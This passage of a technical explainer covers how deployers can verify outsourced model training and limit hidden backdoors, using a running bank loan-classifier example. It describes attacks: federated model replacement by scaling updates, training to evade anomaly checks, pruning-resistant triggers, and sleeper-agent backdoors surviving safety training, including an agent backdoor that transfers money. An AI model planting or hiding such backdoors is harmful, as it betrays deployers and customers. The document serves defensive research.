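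*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove how a finished language model scores on a test. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot prepare the model for them. The trainer then proves the score without revealing the weights. The auditor can choose what to measure, such as how well the model predicts the texts or how differently it performs on two groups of customers. For a 512-token text, the benchmarked parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

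Despite the paper's title, the trainer proves nothing about how it trained the model. A bank that has the weights can run the test itself, so the method is useful mainly to a bank that can use the model only through a service. Like any test on chosen texts, it will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in those texts.

### How secure hardware signs for the training

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Training in one works roughly like this:

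1. The processor loads the training program into protected memory and computes its hash, called a measurement.
2. The program reads the data and starting weights, hashes them and trains the model.
3. The program hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs a statement with a key that the chip maker has certified.

The signed statement is called an attestation. For the loan classifier, the bank could check it as follows:

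| Entry in the attestation | What the bank compares it with |
|---|---|
| Hash of the training program | The program that the bank has read |
| Hash of the loan records | The records agreed in the contract |
| Hash of the starting weights | The agreed starting weights |
| Hash of the finished weights | The file it received |
| A random number from the bank | The number it sent, which shows that the statement is new |

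An attestation ties the listed data to the training, which an ordinary signed training record does not do. The same program hashes the data and trains on them, and the contractor cannot change that program without changing the measurement the processor signs. Someone still has to read the program, because the processor will also sign for a bad one. *Laminator*, a research system, uses such attestations to back up the descriptions that accompany models and datasets.

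The processor performs the training calculations in the ordinary way, so this is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and avoids the mismatch between whole numbers and floating-point numbers. Secure environments were long limited to general-purpose processors, which are slow at training. GOAT, a hybrid system from 2020, therefore trained on an ordinary graphics chip and verified randomly chosen steps inside secure hardware. As with any check that replays random steps, a trainer that cheats in only a few steps has a good chance of going undetected.

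Some AI chips now have secure environments of their own. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current versions as typically unsuitable for large-scale training and for running models with several terabytes of weights. The bank's 8-billion-parameter model takes up only 16 gigabytes, so its size is no obstacle.

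### Attacks on secure hardware

An attestation can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret. A contractor that extracts the key from one processor can sign a statement about training that never took place, and the statement would pass all the bank's checks. Extracting the key is easier if the processor is in the contractor's own office. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to recover attestation keys from Intel processors, with a device placed between the processor and its memory. The AViD summary warns that secure environments typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and recommends enclosures that block tampering or at least record it. The bank can also require the contractor to rent the machine from a cloud company, so that the contractor never has physical access, but the bank must then trust the cloud company not to help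 the contractor cheat.

Side channels are another weakness. An attacker who cannot read the protected memory may still learn something from how long a calculation takes or the order in which the program accesses memory. This mainly threatens secret data, but it also threatens the attestation if the attacker can work out the key. Su and colleagues cite recent work finding that AI programs inside secure hardware can still be exposed to attacks through the processor's design or the host machine.

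Even without an attacker, the bank depends on the chip maker. The maker designs the isolation and manages the keys, and the bank can inspect neither. This may be acceptable for a loan classifier, since a large chip maker has little reason to help one contractor cheat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this dependence a serious obstacle to international agreements on AI, because few companies make such chips and a government may not trust another country's supplier.

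### How ready are the two routes?

More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop in May 2026. According to the workshop summary, many of the approaches discussed were not yet ready for use at scale, but participants thought stronger assurance was becoming technically feasible. They paid considerable attention to proving which model a service is running, which the summary describes as commercially useful and apparently feasible with current methods. The summary says proofs of inference have become much faster in the past two years, and lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. It predicts that useful assurance will combine several methods with different weaknesses.

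| | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the bank must trust | The developers of the proof software, and cryptographers' assumptions | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Computation | About 1,000 times the ordinary step for LoRA, probably far more for full training | Far less than a proof |
| Size of model | 10 million parameters with all weights trained, 13 billion with LoRA | Typically unsuitable for large-scale training |
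| Main weakness | Cost | Stolen keys and side channels |

### When nobody can look at the data

Like a complete replay, a cryptographic proof or secure hardware shows only that the contractor followed the stated procedure on the committed data, not that the procedure or the data were good. A zero-knowledge proof also makes bad data harder to find because it hides the records. Someone who replays the training can search them for a thousand suspicious loans ending in 417, but someone who only checks the proof can't.

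The contractor can reduce this problem by also proving that its training data came from the participating banks. If each bank published a commitment to its records before handing them over, the contractor could prove that every training record matches one of these commitments. Its 1,000 altered copies would match none, so it could not complete the proof. A trainer that collects text from the web cannot offer the same assurance, because nobody has a list of harmless pages to compare the text with.

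## Does it help to divide the training among several parties?

A client that doesn't fully trust any one trainer could hire two of them, or do part of the training itself. How much this helps depends on how the parties divide the work:

- Several parties carry out the same steps, and the client compares their results.
- Each party does a different part, such as half of the steps or some of the layers.
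- Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a server averages the results.

Giving each party a different part of the training protects the client least. If one contractor does the first half of the steps and another does the second half, either can plant a backdoor. Honest training in the second half might not remove a backdoor planted in the first, since Souly and colleagues' backdoor weakened only slowly under clean training. A client that does the last part itself is in effect fine-tuning someone else's model.

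The model can also be split by layers. *Agora* (2026) describes how Pluralis Research trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. It used 330 machines connected over the internet, mostly consumer computers, whose owners could join or leave at any time. Each participant held only one stage of the model, and nobody had all the weights. This prevents a participant from stealing the model, but not necessarily from tampering with it. The Lazarus attack needed fewer than ten neurons, so one stage may be enough to hide a backdoor.

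### Giving several providers the same steps

Hengrui Jia, who led the work on proof-of-learning, later applied repetition to outsourced training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, present a method for clients who have little computing power of their own:

1. The client fixes the data, starting weights and settings, and chooses a primary provider to do the whole training.
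2. It divides the training into sub-runs of, say, 2,000 steps and downloads the weights after each one.
3. For some sub-runs, chosen at random, it sends the same weights and instructions to several other providers.
4. It measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
5. It looks for a tight cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest providers. If too few of the primary provider's distances fit this cluster, the client rejects its work.

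Suppose there are four providers, at least three of them honest, and the client measures these invented distances:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.11 |
| A and D | 0.45 |
| B and D | 0.60 |
| C and D | 0.72 |

The three honest providers, A, B and C, form three pairs, and the three most similar distances all come from those pairs. D appears in none of them, so D is the suspect. The client doesn't have to set a tolerance for rounding errors in advance, as it would in proof-of-learning, because the honest providers' results show how much honest training varies.

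Jia and colleagues compare two models by hiding random parts of sample images and recording how each model's answers change. They tested the method with 16 simulated providers, including eight malicious ones that each planted a different backdoor. The triggers included small patches like those in BadNets, slight distortions of the whole image and patterns generated by a second network.

Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, the method correctly classified 239 of 240 providers. It detected every malicious provider and wrongly flagged one honest provider. In a smaller test on a text classifier, it correctly identified three honest providers and two malicious ones.

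The researchers also tested attackers who knew the method. Some trained the backdoor in very small steps to keep the malicious weights close to honest ones. This defeated a version of the method that compares weights directly, but not the version that compares behaviour. Others trained their models to imitate a clean model on the partly hidden images, but still could not get close enough to the honest cluster.

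#### What repetition requires

The method assumes that malicious providers do not collude or use the same backdoor. If they returned the same backdoored model, the distances between their copies would be zero, and their cluster could be the tightest. When Jia and colleagues simulated 15 providers, five of which returned identical backdoored models, the method still worked because most providers were honest. They warn that it would make many errors if there were at least as many colluding providers as honest ones.

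The standard version needs about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, whether the total is eight or 22. With five providers, a different statistical test made no mistakes, but its threshold was fitted to those experiments. With only two, the client can see that their results differ but needs a dispute protocol to tell which one is wrong.

Repetition is also expensive. One of the paper's examples has 45 sub-runs. If the client has seven more providers each repeat the same five, it buys 35 extra sub-runs, which adds 78% to the cost of training. The chance of catching a provider that cheats in only one sub-run is 5/45, or 11%. A verifier that replayed those five sub-runs itself would have the same chance with only 11% more computation, but it would need computing power and a reliable tolerance.

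The client must send its data to every provider, and a bank may not be allowed to share loan records. The comparison of behaviour works only for classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no suitable distance measure for models that generate text. Like a replay, the check misses a backdoor that was already in the model when the repeated sub-run began.

A client could instead test a provider with a trial job. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a consumer protection authority that orders a training job and compares the resulting model with its own collection of clean and poisoned models. A good result is useful only if the provider treats real customers the same way.

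### Averaging the work of ten banks

In each round of federated learning, the server averages the changes to the model that the participants send back. The participants never see each other's records, so none of them can repeat the whole training.

Suppose ten banks train the loan classifier together, and the shared loan weight is −0.10. Nine honest banks propose changes of −0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0, 0, 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, which add up to zero. The tenth bank wants to raise the weight to −0.01, a change of 0.09. Averaging the ten changes would reduce a submission of 0.09 to 0.009, so the bank submits ten times as much, 0.9.

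The server can use a less fragile rule than the mean, such as the median or Krum. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values when there are ten. Krum, a rule from 2017, adds up each submission's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and adopts the submission with the lowest total. With ten submissions and one expected attacker, it counts the seven nearest neighbours. The totals are below 0.0001 for the honest banks and about 5.7 for the attacker.

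| Server's rule | Attacker submits | New loan weight | Estimated chance of repayment, $30,000 application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | −0.091 | 47% |
| Mean | 0.9 | −0.01 | 91% |
| Median | 0.9 | −0.10 | 40% |
| Krum | 0.9 | −0.10 | 40% |

If the attacker submitted 900 instead of 0.9, the last two results would stay the same.

### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used the same scaling trick on complete neural networks and called it model replacement. The attacker first trains a backdoored model X from the shared model G. If each participant's change counts for 1/N of the next shared model, the attacker submits:

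change = N × (X − G)

The server divides this by N and adds it to G, which gives X. It also includes the honest participants' changes, but late in training these tend to cancel out, as in the example.

One experiment trained an image classifier with 100 participants, of whom the server selected ten at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes. These features can occur in ordinary photographs, so nobody has to alter an image to trigger the backdoor. The server weighted each participant's change to the model by one hundredth, so the attacker multiplied its own change by 100. After a single round with one malicious participant, the shared model labeled almost 100% of the targeted cars as birds, and its accuracy on the main task did not suffer. The backdoor gradually faded as honest training continued.

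Another experiment trained a model to predict the next word, with about 80,000 Reddit users as participants. An attacker who controlled eight of them could make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word about half the time. An attacker who only poisoned its own training data, without scaling, needed to control at least 50 times as many participants.

Later work is less alarming. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that multiplying the malicious weights by 5 or 10 made a backdoor only slightly more successful and lowered the model's accuracy. It also reports that privacy protections make such scaling difficult in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise describes model replacement as less realistic in real systems. But a server that accepts changes of any size has no protection against an attacker who multiplies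 theirs by 100, so anyone deploying a federated model should ask whether the server limited the size of changes.

#### When honest participants disagree

The median and Krum work well in the example because the honest banks nearly agree. Suppose instead that seven banks lend in cities and propose no change, while three lend to farmers and honestly propose 0.03. The mean is 0.009, but the median is 0, so a shared model updated with the median learns nothing from the three banks that lend to farmers. An attacker could also submit 0.03 without standing out.

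Participants in federated learning usually have different data, and learning from those differences is often the purpose of pooling. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that median rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models in this situation. They also report that Krum made their attack stronger. Krum adopts one participant's submission as the whole update, so an attacker whose submission is chosen doesn't have to outweigh the others in an average.

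When the parties have similar data, an attack is harder even if their updates are simply averaged. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) finds that the attacker then has to scale up its change more, which should also make the change easier to spot.

An attacker who knows the server's test for unusual submissions can include it in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker minimise a combined loss:

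loss = α × (errors on the main task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks)

A lower α makes the attacker put more effort into looking normal. If the server checks only the size of a change, the attacker can scale its change up to the permitted limit.

Privacy protections can prevent the server from checking the submitted changes. These changes can reveal something about a bank's records, so many systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only their sum. For example, one bank adds a secret random number to its change and another subtracts the same number. Each submission is meaningless by itself, but the sum is correct. The server can still compute the mean, but it can't find a median or an outlier without the individual values.

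### How public training runs check strangers' work

Some developers let anyone with suitable hardware contribute to training a large language model. The checks they need depend on whether contributors supply text or changes to the weights.

#### INTELLECT-2: strangers write the training text

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect further trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. Computers contributed by strangers ran the model on mathematics and programming problems and sent back its answers. Prime Intellect's own computers then updated the weights, so the contributors never submitted any. Producing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training, so the contributors' machines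 did most of the computation.

A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model. TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, introduced, detects this with a fingerprint of the model's activations:

1. After every 32 tokens, the contributor takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and their positions. Rounding affects large values least.
2. It stores them compactly as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For example, the points (1, 3) and (2, 5) lie on y = 2x + 1, so the two numbers 2 and 1 can replace four. The real fingerprint takes up 258 bytes.
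3. A validator runs the correct model on the finished text and compares its activations with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. It can process all the tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than writing them one by one.

One comparison counts how many of the 128 values differ in rough size, with a limit of 38. In honest runs on different chips and with different software, the count never exceeded 28. It was at least 67 when someone had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 with a different model. Ong and colleagues report no errors in their experiments, but they chose the limits after looking at these results. They expect slight fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt to be much harder to detect.

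The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A contributor could cheat by having a small model write an answer and then running the large model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check whether the large model would plausibly have chosen those tokens and whether the answer ended naturally. They also recompute which problems the contributor should have received, so that it cannot pick easy ones. Contributors that fail a check are penalised and expelled.

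Contributors also report whether an answer was correct, as a reward of 1 or 0. The published check requires only that rewards lie within permitted bounds, so a false 1 would pass. Jaghouar and colleagues assume that the training computers, the validators and the servers that distribute new weights can be trusted. A deployer therefore has to trust Prime Intellect for all of these, and to trust whoever trained QwQ-32B for the starting weights.

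#### Covenant-72B: strangers change the weights

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let strangers join the main training of a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants each trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps at a time, then uploaded a compressed version of the change in its weights. The other participants downloaded the selected changes and averaged them.

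A validator scores each submitted change by applying it to the model and measuring how much the loss falls on a small sample of text. It scores only some participants each round and keeps a long-term ranking. To check whether participants did their own work, it compares the drop in loss on their assigned text with the drop on random text. If the loss falls by 0.06 on assigned text and 0.03 on random text, for example, the participant probably trained on its assignment. If the loss falls more on random text, the participant gets a negative score because it may have copied someone else's work.

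The system also scales each change relative to the median size, so that no participant can dominate the average. In the ten-bank example, the attacker's change would shrink from 0.9 to the median of 0.0015 and move the average by only 0.00015. This makes it much harder to replace the model in a single round, but an attacker who is selected repeatedly can still shift the model a little each time.

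The loss test is a poor defence against a backdoor. A participant could train on its assigned text and a few poisoned examples, and its change would still lower the loss on the validator's samples, which are unlikely to contain the trigger. The scores are good evidence that participants contributed useful work, but they do little to rule out other changes. The deployer also relies on the validator to select submissions honestly and on the developers, who did the final fine-tuning themselves.

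### When more parties mean less risk

Suppose every party independently has a 1% chance of being malicious, and any malicious party that can plant a backdoor does so.

| Arrangement | Who can plant a backdoor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer | The trainer | 1% |
| Two trainers repeat every step and must agree exactly | Both together | 0.01% at most |
| Two trainers do half of the steps each | Either one | 2% |
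| Ten banks, plain average | Any of them | 9.6% |
| 330 contributors, no effective checks | Any of them | 96% |

If each of k parties can do harm alone and has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99^k, which rises with every added party. Checks such as a limit on the size of each change help because they force an attacker to control more participants or take part in more training rounds.

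The 0.01% figure depends on the two trainers being independent, so they should not rent machines in the same data centre. They must also follow identical instructions, so repeating the training suits a client that is buying computing power rather than expertise. A bank that hires two contractors for their expertise will get two different classifiers, even if both are honest. It can still run both and have an employee review the applications on which they disagree, such as one for $20,417 that only one classifier approves.

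## Can the deployer limit the harm from a backdoor it has not found?

A deployer can limit the damage from a backdoor without knowing that one exists. A bank does this when it sends the $20,417 application to an employee because two classifiers disagree. The deployer can also change the model in the hope that an unknown trigger will stop working, or restrict the actions that the model's output can cause.

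### Why clean training often leaves a backdoor in place

The simplest change is to fine-tune the model on clean data. Suppose the bank trains the contractor's neural network further on a million genuine loans. Hardly any of the loan amounts end in 417, so almost nothing in the training would change the unit that recognises those digits. The backdoor may weaken a little, but it is likely to survive.

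*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The table shows how often the backdoors worked, averaged over three kinds of trigger. The last column gives results for the paper's own method, which plants known triggers and then removes them.

| Model | Untreated | After clean fine-tuning | After planting and removing known triggers |
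|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

The Mistral average combines very different results for different triggers. After clean fine-tuning, a one-word trigger worked only 1.6% of the time, while a longer one still worked 100% of the time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that clean fine-tuning nearly erased simple triggers from two small models, but not triggers that the attacker had designed to survive it.

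*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave an early warning. According to a summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some triggered behaviours survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour). The summary adds that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

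Pruning deletes units instead of retraining them. The bank runs clean applications through the network and removes the units that hardly ever respond. The unit for 417 would be among the first removed. An attacker who expects this can train the network to use the same units for the trigger and for ordinary inputs, so deleting them damages the model.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) pruned image classifiers and then fine-tuned them. This disabled most backdoors that caused one particular wrong answer. A backdoor that made a traffic-sign network give any wrong answer still worked 29% of the time, down from 99%. When the attacker had prepared for pruning, it worked 37% of the time, down from 90%.

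### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Clean data gives training no trigger to work on, but the deployer can supply one:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model so that a trigger of the deployer's choice causes a harmless, recognisable response.
2. Fine-tune it again on inputs with that trigger and normal answers, until the model ignores the trigger.

The deployer hopes the second step will also disable triggers it does not know about. Lin and colleagues found that the new backdoors and the attacker's produce similar activations in the model's last layer, and that the planted response tends to replace the attacker's. Correcting the planted response then also corrects the attacker's.

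Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far removing one backdoor also disables others. They studied eight kinds of backdoor in six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing one backdoor at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French, but removing one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Training on text without any trigger removed none of the backdoors.

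Unlearning one backdoor carried over to another when removing each one changed the model's activations in similar ways. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use this to design a backdoor that resists the method. Nearly all their triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that kind.

The method takes little compute. Planting took 50 training steps and removal took 20. Together they used about 290 million tokens, or 1/50,000 of the text used to train Llama 3 8B. But the extra training can make a model somewhat less capable. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to about 70, whether or not the final training text contained a trigger. Llama 3.1 8B lost about one point.

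Huang and colleagues tried the two steps on agents built from Qwen3-8B. One of their backdoors made the agent transfer money when the user connected from certain internet addresses. Planting a second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Models that had learned to ignore the planted trigger and carry on with the user's task had a completion rate on ordinary tasks about 4 percentage points lower.

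When an attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing the planted backdoor then brought 19 of 21 below the 5% mark. In some models, the attacker's trigger still worked after the first step but produced the planted response. A deployer should therefore plant only harmless responses and never deploy the model between the two steps.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, replace the planted trigger with ordinary material. They train the suspect model on a set of science questions and then make it unlearn them, while continuing to train it on other clean questions. To unlearn the science questions, the method pushes the model's internal representation of them in the opposite direction. Rachapudi and colleagues also retested Lin and colleagues' method:

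| Model | Untreated | Lin and colleagues' method | BackFlush | Perplexity on simple stories, before and after BackFlush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 13.3% | 1.0% | 5.73 and 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 27.1% | 0.8% | 5.83 and 7.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.5% | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.50 and 6.13 |

Accuracy on clean questions rose slightly for two models and fell by about a point for Qwen. Perplexity rose by 11% to 25%, so all three models became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper's text and its results table give different sizes for two of the models, which is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the experiment. Lin and colleagues' method did much worse here than in their own tests, so BackFlush may also do worse when others test it.

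BackFlush includes a detector based on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily than a clean model does. The detector needs a clean model for comparison, which a deployer may not have.

The deployer cannot confirm that any of these methods worked. The bank can check that a trigger it planted itself no longer works, but it cannot test a trigger it does not know about. It also ends up with new weights, which the trainer's signature does not cover, and has to test them again for accuracy and safety.

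### Correcting an answer without examining the model

For some simple prediction tasks, a deployer can prove that a backdoor has lost its effect, even if the backdoor is undetectable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. Suppose someone has rigged a calculator to give wrong answers to a few sums. To find 17 + 25, a user can pick a random number, say 8, enter 17 + 8 and 25 − 8, and add the two answers, 25 and 17, to get 42. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, because whoever rigged the calculator cannot predict which sums it will receive.

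The same trick works for a loan model that is supposed to be linear. Suppose the contractor's network gives the same totals as the four-number formula, except that it adds 6 if the amount ends in 417. A customer asks for $30,417. The bank does not use the network's answer to this application. It picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with it, the second twice as far away as the first:

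| Application | Income (thousands) | Loan (thousands) | Age | Network's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's | 60 | 30.417 | 35 | 5.5583 |
| First altered version | 70 | 35.617 | 39 | −0.4817 |
| Second altered version | 80 | 40.817 | 43 | −0.5217 |

A linear formula changes by equal amounts over equal distances, so the customer's total should be 2 × (−0.4817) − (−0.5217) = −0.4417. This total means a 39% chance of repayment, so the bank refuses. One of the altered applications might end in 417, so the bank repeats the calculation with other lines and takes the median. If five lines give −0.44, −0.44, 11.56, −0.44 and −0.44, the median is still −0.44.

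The proof requires each altered application, taken alone, to look like a random draw from all possible applications, so a trigger rare enough to escape random tests will rarely appear in these queries. The number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs, and the bank needs no labelled examples for the correction itself.

The guarantees depend on what the true relationship in the data looks like:

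| True relationship | Assumption about the inputs | What the deployer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to linear | Spread evenly over a known region without gaps or dents | A corrected answer to each query |
| Close to a polynomial | The same | A corrected answer, with much larger errors |
| Close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree on yes/no inputs | Every combination equally likely | A complete new model |

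In the last case, the method uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter. It then estimates the weight of each combination from the deployer's own labelled data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

All three methods also require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the deployer can test. For linear functions the requirement is strict, because extending a line magnifies small errors. With n inputs, the basic proof requires the model's error on most inputs to be at most 1/(20n) of the error allowed in the corrected answers. If the bank wants totals within 0.3 of the right value for its three inputs, the network has to be within 0.005 on most inputs. A second version reduces the growth of errors from about n to about n^0.9, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the real data is harmless. For polynomials of degree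 d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. With ten inputs and degree 3, that is 729,000, ignoring constant factors.

Real loan data do not meet these conditions, because incomes are not evenly spread and the outcomes are yes or no. If the bank were sure a linear formula fits, it could train the four numbers itself. The method would be most valuable for models that are expensive to train, such as language models, but nobody has shown that their tasks have the required structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually protect real systems.

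### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing is a related technique that uses many slightly altered copies of the input. The deployer runs the model on each copy and takes the majority answer. Suppose the bank changes each loan amount by a random whole number of dollars between −10 and 10. Only about one in 21 copies of a $20,417 application will still end in 417 and trigger the backdoor, so the backdoor won't change the majority answer.

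Smoothing fails against a trainer who expects it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain. It assumes that the model answers correctly for most inputs near the original, but a trainer can make the model wrong for all of them. If the contractor's trigger is any amount from $20,400 to $20,434, every altered copy of the $20,417 application still contains the trigger. The oblivious method avoids this problem because its queries can be far from the original.

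More noise would defeat the wider trigger, but it would also suppress useful narrow rules. Suppose the classifier has correctly learned that loans between $24,000 and $25,000 default unusually often. If the bank adds up to $5,000 of noise in either direction, only about a tenth of the copies of a $24,500 application stay in that range, so the majority vote no longer reflects that rule. Classifying a hundred copies also takes a hundred times as much computation as classifying one.

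Rounding an input loses less useful information when its exact value does not matter. If the bank rounds every loan to the nearest $100 before the model receives it, the digits 417 disappear and the total changes by at most 0.005. The contractor could move the trigger to another input, so the bank should remove needless detail from all of them. For a language model, rewording a customer's message can break a trigger that depends on an exact phrase, but not one that depends on the topic. Rewording may also change the message's meaning.

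### Limiting what a bad output can do

The deployer can also assume that a backdoor works and reduce what the attacker would gain from it. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of controls that a company can update quickly, including input and output filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight, because new weights may arrive too late to stop a new attack. Here is how a bank might apply ordinary security measures to its loan classifier and to a coding assistant that can run commands:

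| Measure | Loan classifier | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | None | Only an internal copy of the software packages it needs |
| Permissions | Receives one application and returns one number | Works on a copy of one project, with a temporary key for that project |
| Independent validation | Fixed rules on income and loan size, and a daily limit on automatic approvals | Tests, a security scanner and review by a developer |
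| Second model | The bank's own logistic regression | A model of separate origin that reviews each change |
| Fallback | Employees decide | Developers work without the assistant |

The classifier cannot steal anything or contact anyone, so a backdoor can cost the bank no more than the loans the classifier wrongly approves. If the contractor's customers obtain 100 automatically approved loans before the first defaults appear, a limit of $25,000 per loan caps the loss at $2.5 million. Sending every application above $5,000 to an employee would lower the cap to $500,000 but give employees more work.

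Comparing the model's decisions with those of a second model can reduce the number that people need to check. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day, and the contractor's network approves 40 that the bank's own formula would refuse. Employees need to check only those 40. The comparison is much weaker if the two models share an origin, since two fine-tuned versions of Llama could contain the same backdoor. Lineage tests can reveal a shared origin, but even unrelated language models may have learned from the same poisoned web pages.

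The coding assistant needs stricter limits because one bad command can cause damage in seconds. The model that ProjectDiscovery altered could disclose a project's credentials because it had access to them. The bank can keep important keys in a separate program that performs only a few permitted operations and never reveals the keys to the assistant. The bank should also allow as few outside connections as possible, since an agent that may upload files to a trusted site can hide stolen data in them.

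These restrictions apply only while the assistant is working. If it writes code with a hidden flaw and a developer accepts it, that code later runs with whatever permissions the bank's servers have. Validation therefore has to cover the code as well as the assistant's actions. A scanner can find known kinds of flaw, and a developer can ask why a change touches files unrelated to the task. Free text, such as slightly slanted insurance advice, is harder to validate because no simple rule separates good answers from bad ones.

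The same weights can therefore be much riskier in one use than in another. Suppose the bank uses one model in two ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone triggers a backdoor. If the model suggests lines of code to a developer, the backdoor might cause $10,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10. If the model is an agent that holds the key to the customer database, the backdoor might cause $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $10,000. Taking away the key would reduce the expected loss a thousandfold without changing the weights.

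### New versions

After every update, the bank can't rely on its earlier tests alone to trust the model, because it ran them on different files. The trainer may have used new data, or someone may have taken over the trainer's account. Even a new chat template, inference engine or compression method can change the model's behaviour.

The bank should therefore pin the version by configuring its software to load files with particular hashes instead of whatever the publisher currently offers under the model's name. When a new version appears, the bank can repeat its checks and run both versions on the same inputs for a while, acting only on the old one's answers. If their decisions differ on 200 of 10,000 loan applications, employees can examine those 200. This exposes changes in ordinary behaviour, but not a new trigger that appears in none of the applications.

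Pinning a model version also keeps its faults in place. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, new variants of their models and changes to the repositories that distribute them. If someone finds a serious flaw in the pinned version, the bank may have to switch to the fallback until it has checked a replacement.

The bank should keep the complete previous package and the software that ran it, and practise switching back before it has to. Switching back stops the new version from doing further harm, but it doesn't undo the harm already done. The bank would still have to cancel any keys the assistant could read, review the code it wrote and re-examine the loans the classifier approved.
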